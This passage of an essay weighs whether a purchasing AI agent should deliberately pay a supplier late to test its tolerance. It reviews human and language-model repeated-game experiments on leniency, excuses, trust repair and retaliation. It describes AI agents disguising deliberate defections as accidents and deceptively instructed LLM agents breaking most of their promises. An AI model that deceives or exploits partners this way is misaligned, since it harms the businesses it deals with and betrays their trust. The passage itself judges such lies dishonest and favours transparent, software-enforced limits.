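Suppose players make the move their strategy prescribes 91% of the time, roughly the estimate at a ratio of 4 with an error rate of 1/8. One player cooperates in round 1, sees the partner defect, and defects in round 2. Tit-for-tat prescribes both moves, so the probability of this sequence under that strategy is 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83. Tit-for-two-tats prescribes cooperation in both rounds, so the probability is 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.08. Multiplying the probabilities for all of a player's rounds shows how well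 each strategy fits, and a computer then finds the mix of strategies that makes all players' moves most probable. When the team tested this method on simulated players whose strategies they had chosen, the estimated shares were close to the true ones.

The method works better when games have noise, because two people who cooperate throughout an error-free game reveal no more about their strategies than the supplier did in its first twelve months. The estimates for games without noise are therefore less certain. These are the results at a ratio of 4.

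| Strategy | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient strategies, including unconditional cooperation | 40% | 82% | 63% |
| Tit-for-tat, or the same with two rounds of punishment | 29% | 4% | 10% |
| Grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Defects from the start | 16% | 11% | 23% |

The lenient group includes people who wait for two or three bad rounds in a row and then defect permanently, so some of them would tolerate one probe but not a series. The team found no evidence that anyone played win-stay lose-shift, the strategy that causes the agent's largest possible loss in the list of losses above. Win-stay lose-shift was an equilibrium at this ratio, but the team had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate just after both sides had defected.

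These shares can stand in for the probabilities that the purchasing agent lacked. The calculation uses the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, and leaves out people who defect from the start, since the agent would already have noticed them. If the agent pays late once and then pays on time for long enough to end any short retaliation, it loses 6.6 on average with the shares from the error-free games, but only 0.5 with those from the games with an error rate of 1/8. Nearly all of the difference comes from grim trigger, which also makes the result fragile. At a ratio of 2.5 and the same error rate, the estimated share of grim trigger was 11%, and the loss would be 3.9. The estimated shares of grim trigger may also be too high, because the list had no strategies that punish for three or more rounds and then stop.

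Lenient strategies did well because they kept partnerships going after accidental defections. With an error rate of 1/8, two players who always mean to cooperate have a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a slip, so grim trigger ends most good partnerships by accident. Defecting in response to a slip saves the 2 units that cooperation costs, but at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, each round of mutual cooperation is worth 6. Against the mix of strategies people actually used, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 units a game, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection earned the most.

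Leniency can also be exploited. A partner playing tit-for-two-tats never retaliates against someone who defects every other round. At a ratio of 4, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use, but nobody seems to have tried it. Some players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, in the hope that their partner would mistake the defections for errors. In every treatment, an estimated 2% or less of players cooperated once and then always defected.

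### An allowance meant for accidents

Many of the players wrote that they had let a first defection pass because they assumed it was an error, which was often a sound assumption. Suppose a partner who has cooperated so far intends to defect in 2% of rounds, and errors reverse one move in eight. The probability that a given defection was an accident is

(0.98 × 0.125) / (0.98 × 0.125 + 0.02 × 0.875) = 0.875.

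A partner who knows these rates should usually excuse the defection. The probability that it was an error falls to 0.56 if the player intends to defect in 10% of rounds, and to zero if errors never occur.

People make allowances for errors, so they probably excuse a deliberate probe because it looks like an accident. Frequent probing would then make the agent's real accidents harder to excuse. This is an inference, because the experimenters did not script any deliberate defections. If it is right, people who can see that their partner meant to defect should be less lenient.

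Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran a version of the experiment that can test this. After each round, players saw both the move their partner had intended and the move that resulted. The experimenters compared this treatment with games where intentions were hidden and with games without errors. They measured leniency in the visible-intentions treatment after a partner's first intended defection.

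| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 28% | 15% |

At a ratio of 4, the prediction is about half right, because leniency fell when players could see that the defection was deliberate but stayed above the level in games without errors. Only 40 people played this treatment, so the size of the drop is uncertain. At a ratio of 1.5, leniency hardly changed, but this comparison is harder to interpret because cooperation becomes an equilibrium at that ratio only when intentions are visible. Seeing intentions therefore gave players more reason to save the partnership, as well as less need to guess what their partner meant.

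An allowance for errors probably explains only some of the leniency, because people often overlook a defection they know to be deliberate. In the two columns where they could tell, they overlooked it 42 to 55% of the time when cooperation was very valuable and 15 to 28% when it was not. A prober shouldn't count on this leniency, because the chance of retaliation is at least 45% even when cooperation is very valuable.

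When players could see that their partner's actual move differed from the intended one, their next move matched the intention 82% of the time. At a ratio of 4, overall cooperation was 75% with visible intentions, almost as high as without errors, and 59% with hidden ones. At a ratio of 1.5, however, an estimated 15% of players counted defections against their partner even when they could see that these were accidental.

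A partner may also have indirect evidence of intent. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a noisy game in which both players' signals are identical whenever they choose the same action, so if the signals differ, the players know that their actions did too. A probe would be harder to mistake for noise in such a game, much as a late payment is harder to blame on the bank if the bank publishes its outages.

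### What an excuse is worth

An agent whose intentions are hidden can still say what it meant to do. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 312 people in Nottingham, using the same continuation probability, an error rate of 1/8 and ratios of 1.5 and 2. In half of the sessions, players sent a message with every move saying which move they had chosen. The message could be false, and players could not apologise or make promises.

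The table shows how often players cooperated after a partner's defection, depending on the partner's last two moves and messages.

| Partner's last two rounds | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected but claimed to have chosen cooperation | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
| Defected twice and claimed to have chosen cooperation both times | 16% | 7% |

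Cooperation was about twice as likely after a single excuse as after an admission, but a partner who gave a second excuse in a row fared worse than one who had defected once and admitted it. This roughly fits the calculation with error rates, because two accidents in a row should happen in only one of every 64 pairs of rounds.

Most claims that a defection was accidental were false. Only 24% were true at a ratio of 2, and 8% at a ratio of 1.5. Nearly everyone lied at least once, and more than half of players' first defections in a game came with a false message. At a ratio of 1.5, the most profitable strategy was to always defect and always claim to have chosen cooperation. At a ratio of 2, cooperative players did slightly better than such liars in simulations based on the strategies people used.

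The messages raised first-round cooperation from 47% to 60% at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1.5, cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, though the drop was only marginally significant. Arechar and colleagues suggest that players did not believe claims of good intentions when cooperating was not in the sender's interest, and that the messages may have made them more suspicious. A purchasing agent might well succeed once in passing off a probe as a bank error, but it would be lying to its partner. If the bank really did make an error the following month, the true explanation would sound to the partner like another excuse.

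### People facing a machine

People also defect late in games where they have nothing to learn. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, 100 students played 24 games each against the grim-trigger robot, and before every choice the screen showed them what the robot would do next. Thirteen of the games lasted more than one round. Twenty-nine of the students cooperated at first and then switched to defection for the rest of the game in at least five of these. They could not have been investigating the robot's strategy, because they already knew it.

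Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, who ran the experiment, think that many of these students were "sniping", or trying to defect in the last round, before the robot could punish them. This was a gamble because the games ended at random. Someone who guessed every ending correctly would have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 for the best policy without such luck. The threat of permanent retaliation did not stop people from defecting in later rounds, but it did affect how they started. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7.

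About half of the students (52%) also cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which could only lose them points. The researchers suggest that some may have wanted to check that the robot behaved as described. Inattention may also explain this, especially for the 24% who did it in three or more games. A January 2026 version of *Facing the Grim Truth*, which adds more groups of participants, reports that only 1 to 3% of people played exactly as theory recommends. An agent should therefore be careful about assuming that a human partner's late defection was planned.

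More recently, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, paired people online with less predictable machines, which were learning algorithms that either imitated human play or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on which kind of opponent they faced, and theory predicted their cooperation better when the algorithm maximised profit.

None of this shows whether people would excuse a machine's first defection after a long run of cooperation. The calculation with error rates is a reason to doubt that they would. If a supplier believes that software pays 0.1% of invoices late by accident and 2% late on purpose, it should give a late payment only about a 5% chance of being an accident. A human bookkeeper known to be forgetful would get more benefit of the doubt for the same delay.

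### Small stakes and strangers

At the Harvard laboratory, 30 units were worth a dollar, so even at the highest ratio a defection cost the partner only about 27 cents. Players typically took 1.3 seconds to decide and earned $22 on average for a session of about 90 minutes. They never met the same partner twice, and the matching prevented their behaviour from indirectly affecting later partners. By contrast, a supplier may need the money from the late invoice to pay wages, and it can warn other suppliers. It can also end the relationship, whereas the players had to stay until the computer ended the game.

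The percentages vary even between groups of students. According to Arechar and colleagues, another team replicated the Harvard results almost exactly at Caltech. But in their own Nottingham sessions without messages, which used the same set-up at a ratio of 2, first-round cooperation was 47%, compared with 75% at Harvard. They attribute this to different participants or a different sequence of game lengths. The ranking of the treatments is likely to carry over to commerce better than the exact percentages.

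The laboratory players also knew the exact error rate and had usually known their partner for only a few rounds. The supplier has to estimate the error rate from twelve months of punctual payments. That record is a reason to excuse one late payment, because it suggests that the agent means well, but it also suggests that the agent rarely makes mistakes, which makes an accident less plausible.

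## What a violation does to trust, and what repairs it

A supplier that decides the late payment was deliberate may keep shipping promptly and still trust the agent less. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another party's intentions or behaviour. The supplier makes itself vulnerable by shipping goods a month before the company pays. If it demands payment in advance, it can ship just as fast while risking very little. The payoff table would still show 3 points for each side, even though the supplier no longer relies on the agent and the company has to pay a month earlier.

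Such guarded cooperation may even slow the return of trust. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) cites an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts hindered the growth of trust because people attributed their partner's good conduct to the contract. Similarly, a supplier that responds to a probe with strict penalty clauses might give the agent little credit for paying on time afterwards.

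Kim and colleagues distinguish a person's willingness to rely on someone from the beliefs behind it. They concentrate on beliefs about competence, which means having the skills the job requires, and integrity, which means keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Other researchers add benevolence, or goodwill. A trust violation is an act that gives a partner reason to think less of the actor's competence, integrity or benevolence.

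### Which belief a probe damages

People give more weight to successes than failures when they judge competence, but more weight to dishonest acts than honest ones when they judge integrity. Excellent work is good evidence of competence because an incompetent person could not have produced it, while poor work proves little because competent people have bad days. An honest act proves little about integrity because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them. But most people assume that only a dishonest person would embezzle, so a single case is enough to convince them that someone is dishonest.

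The agent's twelve punctual payments show that it can pay on time, and one late payment does not disprove that. The punctual payments are weaker evidence of integrity, because an agent waiting for a good moment to exploit the supplier would also have paid on time.

*Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli and colleagues) describes an integrity violation as a deliberate abuse of someone's trust for personal gain. A probe that the supplier discovers fits most of this description, because the agent paid late on purpose and gained both information and a week's use of the money. The supplier has no new reason to doubt that the agent can pay on time, but it has good reason to doubt the agent's goodwill. If the agent also promised a date it meant to miss, or blamed the bank, the supplier has reason to doubt its honesty too.

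Some partners may still treat a machine's probe as a fault. An employer who finds that its agent placed a €10,300 order to test a €10,000 limit could decide that the software is badly designed, which is a complaint about competence. How the partner classifies the act matters because the best response to one kind of violation can be the worst response to another.

### Apology and denial

In the first experiment by Kim and colleagues, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that staff at her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Depending on the version, the staff said she had done it intentionally or because she knew the tax rules poorly. The candidate then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility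 and blamed office politics.

A pilot study with 71 other students measured the effect of each accusation before the candidate replied. On a seven-point scale, the accusation of intent cut her perceived integrity from 5.1 to 2.1 and the students' willingness to hire her from 4.8 to 2.0. The accusation of ignorance cut her perceived competence from 5.6 to 2.7, but willingness to hire her fell less, from 5.3 to 3.3.

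A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board on whether the accusation was true. The table combines the two experiments.

| Accusation | Board's ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Intent | None | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
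| Ignorance | Guilty | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Intent | Guilty | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Intent | Innocent | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

When the board had not ruled on the violation, an apology worked better if the candidate was accused of acting out of ignorance, and a denial worked better if she was accused of acting intentionally. Apologising for an intentional act confirms the intent, which is what people find most damaging. But once the board had found her guilty of acting intentionally, a denial no longer helped her perceived integrity, and students were over a point less willing to hire her than if she had apologised.

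An agent that denies a probe is lying, and like the guilty candidate, it may be found out later, because its actions are logged. Kim and colleagues worry that their results give people a reason to lie, because the students penalised a false denial of intent on only some measures. An agent that apologises for every late payment as if it had chosen to pay late will also lose trust, over delays that were the bank's fault (last row of the table).

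An apology for an intentional act seems to restore willingness to hire more than it restores belief in the person's integrity. Willingness to hire was 1.6 points higher after the apology than in the pilot just after the accusation, while perceived integrity was only 0.6 points higher. The comparison is rough because the groups of students were different, but it suggests that a supplier could accept an agent's apology, continue the contract and still think the agent dishonest.

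The students were judging a stranger, and a long partnership may work differently. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of social dilemmas by Bottom and others, in which admitting an offence restored cooperation better than denying it if the interaction had been short, but less well if it had been long.

### Taking money and lying about it

The students in the hiring experiments had lost nothing themselves, but Schweitzer and colleagues studied people who could lose real money. In each of seven rounds, their 262 participants each received $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. If they passed it, the experimenters tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. Participants knew that one randomly chosen round would determine their pay.

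The experimenters scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a false handwritten promise that the partner would return $12. Before round 3, the partner sent an apology, a promise to always return $9, both, or neither.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the probability that a participant would pass the money. The first two rows apply to participants who had received no false promises, and the last row to those who received no message in round 3. The researchers extrapolated the long-run figures from their statistical model.

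| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in round 3 | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology in round 3 | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| False promises in rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

The promise brought people back sooner, but by round 6 a partner who returned $9 each time without promising anything had almost caught up. Participants who had received false promises recovered much less of their willingness to pass than everyone else, even though they saw exactly the same repayments. A new promise also had little effect on them at first, adding only about 7 points in round 3.

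None of the apology's effects was statistically significant. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their apology contained no explanation, compensation or commitment. The successful apology in the hiring experiments included a promise that the offence would not happen again, which may explain much of its success.

Lying earned more at first but less later. With no message in round 3, a partner who had made the false promises would have earned $12.92 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.30 for one who had taken the money without promising anything. The liar would then have earned $3.31 a round in rounds 3 to 6, compared with $5.20, and $4.71 a round in the long run, compared with $8.04. If the game had continued at the long-run rates after round 6, the liar's early lead of about $9 would have disappeared in round 7. An agent that measured a probe's results over only a month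 or two could easily record this kind of lie as a success.

The agent's statements before a probe may therefore matter as much as the probe. If the agent confirms on the 28th that the money will arrive on the 30th, then withholds it to see what happens, it has done what the lying partner did. If it pays late without having confirmed anything, it is closer to the partner who sent no messages, although the supplier could fairly reply that the contract was already a promise to pay on time.

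Trust probably recovers less well in business than it did in the experiment. Even in rounds when participants kept their money, they learned what their partner would have returned. A supplier that has stopped dealing with the agent gets no such evidence of better behaviour. The violations also came at the start, between strangers, whereas the purchasing agent would be breaking a year-old pattern. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a theory that violations do more damage in established relationships, but their experiment did not test it.

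### When a machine makes the mistake

Experiments with robots have mostly tested these same repairs, with modest results. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants. Attempting a repair worked better than not attempting one, and apologies and explanations worked best. But the average effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

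Repeated mistakes are harder still to repair. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) studied a robot co-worker that violated people's trust several times and tried to repair it. According to *Robot*, a University of Michigan news account, the experiment had 240 participants and the robot used four strategies: apologising, denying, explaining and promising. None of them fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after the third mistake.

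*Having the Right Attitude* (2022), an earlier experiment by the same pair, shows how such tests can make it hard for a machine to regain trust. Its 100 participants checked ten boxes that a robot brought them in a virtual warehouse. The robot brought the wrong box the third, sixth and ninth times, so it never got more than two right in a row. In the promise condition it said, "I'll do better next time and get the right box", and then broke that promise twice. Its explanation was only that the serial number had been wrong, which gave no reason for the error. A supplier that has been paid on time for a year has much more reason to think a lapse unusual, and could be given a much better explanation.

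Chatbots can regain some trust after a single error. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used a customer-service agent in a simulated online shop. The agent either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand at all. Trust was higher when it then apologised, explained the error or offered alternative options than when it attempted no repair. Asking the customer questions did not raise trust, perhaps because people dislike having to help fix a fault they did not cause. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment with 162 people, participants generally preferred apologies with an explanation, but after a biased answer they preferred an apology that acknowledged the answer's emotional effect. These preferences may not predict whether people would rely on the chatbot again.

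Announcing a model update, a repair that only software can offer, restored trust best in an experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. The 300 participants judged a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, it either announced that its model had been updated, apologised, promised to improve, denied its mistakes or gave no message. Trust rose above its starting level after the announced update. Apology was the next most effective, followed by the promise and no message, and denial was the least effective.

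A continually learning agent could often truthfully tell the supplier that it has been updated. But the supplier might take this as a warning, since an agent whose behaviour changed last month could change again next month. In the experiment, accuracy improved with the update and stayed higher, which a learning agent can't always guarantee.

Pareek and colleagues also found that when the AI misidentified familiar animals, people relied on it less for obscure animals, where they could not check its answers. Similarly, a supplier that catches the agent deliberately paying late may start to doubt its order forecasts, even if those were honest and accurate.

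It isn't clear whether people forgive machines less than they forgive other people. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of a paper called *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, describes experiments in which an adviser gave several accurate estimates and then a badly wrong one. After an error and an apology, reliance, measured as the weight people gave to the advice, fell by 0.45 for an AI adviser and 0.34 for a human expert. A simple apology did not restore reliance on the AI. In a weight-estimation task, blaming its input data helped the AI more than admitting its own limitations.

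In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an older study with only 37 participants, people thought better of AI agents that accepted the blame. The two studies measured different things, and people may admire an agent for admitting a mistake but also take the admission as a reason to rely on it less. Either way, an agent that chose to pay late would be dishonest if it blamed its data.

Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, found the opposite pattern in a laboratory experiment where participants built block structures with either a person or a robot. Participants trusted the robot less at the start, but their trust fell further after a mistake by the human than after one by the robot. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its original level, while trust in the human did not. Willingness to rely on each partner recovered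 less evenly, and the gap in favour of the human widened again. A company that surveyed its partners after a probe could find that their general opinion of the agent had recovered while they still avoided depending on it.

### When the violation was a choice

The robots and chatbots described so far made mistakes, whereas a probing agent acts deliberately. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) directly compares violations caused by mistakes with those caused by deliberate choices. In a simulated military mission, participants followed a human or robot partner that was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken a risky route because it was the fastest.

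Explaining a mistake restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. This is the best direct evidence that a truthful account of a deliberate choice repairs less trust than a truthful account of a mistake.

The partner on the mission took the risky route for a goal the participant shared, whereas the purchasing agent delayed the payment as a probe for its own company's benefit. The supplier might therefore be less willing than the participant to accept the explanation. But a week's delay is a much smaller harm than an ambush, and the supplier might not care much about the reason if it got its money.

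*I don't believe you* (2019) measured retaliation as well as opinion. In its experiment, 82 people played a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot framed the broken promise as a matter of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied it. People were most likely to retaliate when the robot framed it as a matter of integrity and denied it. Kim and colleagues had found denial the better response to an unproven charge of dishonesty, but these players had seen the broken promise for themselves. The supplier also has direct evidence, in its bank statement.

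Compensating people for the damage may repair trust better than any message. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues studied a robot that repeatedly violated people's trust during a shared task (*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, 2025). Moral violations did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation was the most effective repair and also reduced people's discomfort.

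Like the atonement that Sugden described, compensation is also evidence of the agent's motive. When the supplier tolerates a late payment, the agent gains 2 points and the supplier loses 3, so an agent that compensates the supplier in full ends up 1 point worse off than if it had paid on time. It would accept that only if it valued the information at more than 1 point, or if it hoped the supplier would tolerate future late payments for which it did not intend to compensate. Compensating once cannot rule out the second motive, but compensating after every probe would.

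### Apologising for something the agent will do again

According to Kim and colleagues, an apology can repair trust because regret signals that the person will avoid the same offence in future. An agent that intends to keep exploring cannot honestly send that signal. If it tells the supplier that the late payment will not happen again, its next probe will break that promise. If it apologises without mentioning the future, its apology is much the same as the partner's in the money game, and that apology had no detectable effect. A purchasing agent that apologises in March and deliberately pays late again in June also gives the supplier a reason to ignore its next apology.

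The agent could instead say exactly what it did and how often it may do it again. It might write that it held back the last payment to find out whether later payment terms would suit the supplier, and that it will do this at most once a year, for no more than a week, and with interest. It could also state these limits before any probe. The supplier can check whether the agent keeps to a limit, which it can't do with regret, and a second deliberate delay within the year would show that the agent had lied.

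Keeping to the limit should make it more believable. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent will keep its word and a 50% chance that it is an opportunist that pays late in one month out of four. An opportunist would get through six months without a late payment with probability 0.75⁶, or about 0.18. If all six payments arrive on time, the supplier should therefore raise its confidence in the agent's word to

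0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18) ≈ 0.85.

After twelve months of punctual payments, the supplier's confidence should be about 97%. If an earlier lie had cut its initial confidence to 10%, it would reach only about 38% after six months and 78% after twelve. People may regain trust more slowly than this calculation predicts, since the participants who had received false promises were still holding back after four rounds of fair repayments. A patient opportunist could also pay punctually all year, as it could have before the first probe.

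The evidence for this reply is indirect. The money game shows that a specific promise can quickly restore cooperation between people when no lie has come before it. But the partner in that game promised never to take the money again, while the purchasing agent would promise to pay late no more than once a year. The mission experiment suggests that the agent's explanation would do little for the supplier's belief in its goodwill, so rebuilding trust would depend mostly on the limit and the interest. None of these experiments studied a machine that admitted to a deliberate test and said how often it would run another.

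The agent must also be able to keep the limit. A bank error in April would look to the supplier like a second probe, so the agent would need to say in advance how it will report accidents and let the supplier verify them. The agent's own learning could also change its payment rule after it had made the commitment. The company can reduce that risk by putting the limit in the payment software, where the agent cannot change it, and by checking that the limit still holds after every update.

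## Language-model agents that probe, retaliate and remember

The supplier may also use an AI agent to handle its orders, in which case another language model has to interpret the late payment. The clearest recorded probe between two such agents is still from the noisy games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, where one copy of Gemma-3-12B defected in round 6.

Each game lasted 30 rounds, although the researchers told the agents in the prompt only that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another. The 10% noise reversed about six of the 60 moves in a typical game, and the prompt included a warning that players sometimes take unintended actions. The researchers gave each agent neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

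Neither agent could send messages in that game. By the time the partner retaliated for the probe, the prober had gone back to cooperating. The prober then retaliated in turn, just as the partner returned to cooperation. The probe could gain the prober at most 2 points in the round where it happened. Mutual defection followed, and over the last ten rounds alone each agent scored 20 points less than it would have under mutual cooperation.

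Two agents that copy each other's last move will keep defecting once they defect in the same round, unless one of them cooperates unprompted. Without messages, neutral agents cooperated only 9% of the time after mutual defection. At that rate, two agents deciding independently would both return to cooperation in the same round less than 1% of the time.

Neutral agents that could exchange messages returned to cooperation 22% of the time, and the messages let them agree on when to do it. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in round 18 they did. The purchasing agent may therefore get more from telling the supplier's agent when the next payment will arrive than from paying it on time and waiting.

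Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not report how often agents made such probes. They prompted the agent before every move to think about what its opponent was likely to do, which may have encouraged this probe.

When agents with deceptive instructions defected, 89% of their messages promised cooperation, and they sometimes passed off a deliberate defection as an accident. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. Lying did not raise their scores in the two-player game, because the partner could stop cooperating. Against a neutral partner, a deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round, while another neutral agent averaged 2.33.

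The deceivers did much better in a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped apples growing. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents couldn't punish the deceiver by refusing to clean without losing apples themselves.

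### One defection, different models

Earlier work had found language models unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a script that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When told in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds and so earned more, which means that failing to see the pattern doesn't fully explain its behavior. Constant defection is also the standard game-theoretic strategy when players know when the game will end, as they did here.

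GPT-4 did start cooperating again when its prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. The possibility of accidents had also made people more lenient in the Harvard experiments. So a model's reaction to a probe may depend partly on whether anyone has told it that payments can be late by accident.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4, telling them their partner might be a person or a machine. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common when GPT-4 had to predict the person's move before choosing its own, but people's scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not change. The researchers did not script a defection by GPT-4, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a machine's probe.

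Newer models differ widely in how they treat a partner that has just defected. The table shows results from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which pooled its cooperation games across all opponents.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
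| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The study classes the Claude models as strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders. But the last column probably makes most of these models look less lenient than they are, because the opponents included scripts that always defect. Tit-for-two-tats always overlooks a first defection, yet over ten rounds against such a script it would cooperate after only one of the nine defections it could respond to, or 11%. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the human leniency rates, and they don't show how Claude or Gemini would respond to one lapse after a year of cooperation. Most of the frontier models also played each opponent only once per game. Cooperation rates also depend on the wording of the prompt, since *Stop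 Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports significant differences between ways of formatting a persona in four models.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* also examined what models did after their own defections. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated again after only 3.4% of the rounds in which its partner had exploited it. After rounds in which Gemini had defected and its partner had cooperated, it returned to cooperation 20.2% of the time. Otherwise it defected again, so exploitation usually followed the original defection, whatever its purpose. In one tournament, OpenAI's model never defected first. This protects a partnership, but an agent that behaves this way never learns whether its partner would have tolerated a defection.

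An experiment with a scripted betrayal comes closer to the purchasing agent's situation, because cooperation was established before the betrayal. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a Cournot game, in which each side chooses a quantity and a larger total reduces what both earn per unit. When each side chooses its best response to the other, both settle on 5.0 and earn 25 a round, but each would earn 28.1 if both held back to 3.75. Two agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 3.75 by round 5 through gradual concessions.

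In round 6 of a separate test, the experimenters raised the rival's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable response to the agent's 3.75. The agent retaliated by raising its own quantity to 5.0. In round 7 the experimenters cut the rival's quantity to 2.5, well below its normal share, and the agent went back to 3.75.

By the game's payoff formula, a rival that betrays a partner still producing 3.75 earns 31.6, which is 3.5 more than it would by cooperating. In the round when it concedes, it can earn at most 21.9, or 6.2 less than by cooperating. The rival restored cooperation quickly, but lost more in doing so than it had gained from the betrayal. Yao and colleagues did not separate the betrayal from the generous concession, so it isn't clear whether returning to 3.75 would have been enough to restore cooperation. In another game, they prompted agents to punish exploitation and match cooperative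 bids. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, their retaliation and forgiveness were partly scripted.

Yao and colleagues also note that agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly and explored conservatively. They report this as a general observation, with no measured rate, but it helps balance the evidence from the round 6 probe.

Some small models barely react when a partner exploits them. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters against scripted partners that were either generous or extortionate. The three models trained to reason at length cooperated 49 percentage points less often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. The two ordinary instruction-tuned models cooperated 7 points more often on average. This was mainly because Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more with partners that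 had just exploited it, so a partner that probed it would find it easy to exploit.

The reasoning models had a different weakness. In some of its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B considered only the current round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round but leaves out retaliation. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total made Qwen distinguish much more sharply between generous partners, with whom it kept cooperating, and extortionate ones, with whom it quickly stopped. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model that Jung and colleagues tried it on.

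### The late payment stays on the record

A supplier's clerk may forget a late payment after a few months, but a language-model agent can see the full payment history each time it makes a decision. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how cooperation changes with the number of past rounds agents can see, from none to 80. Groups of two or three copies of the same model played a game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for a high total payoff over the long term.

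The study tested seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma; a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pool; a trust game; and the traveler's dilemma, in which players are tempted to undercut each other's claims. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. The table shows some of the results.

| Game | Model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
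|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The other five models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
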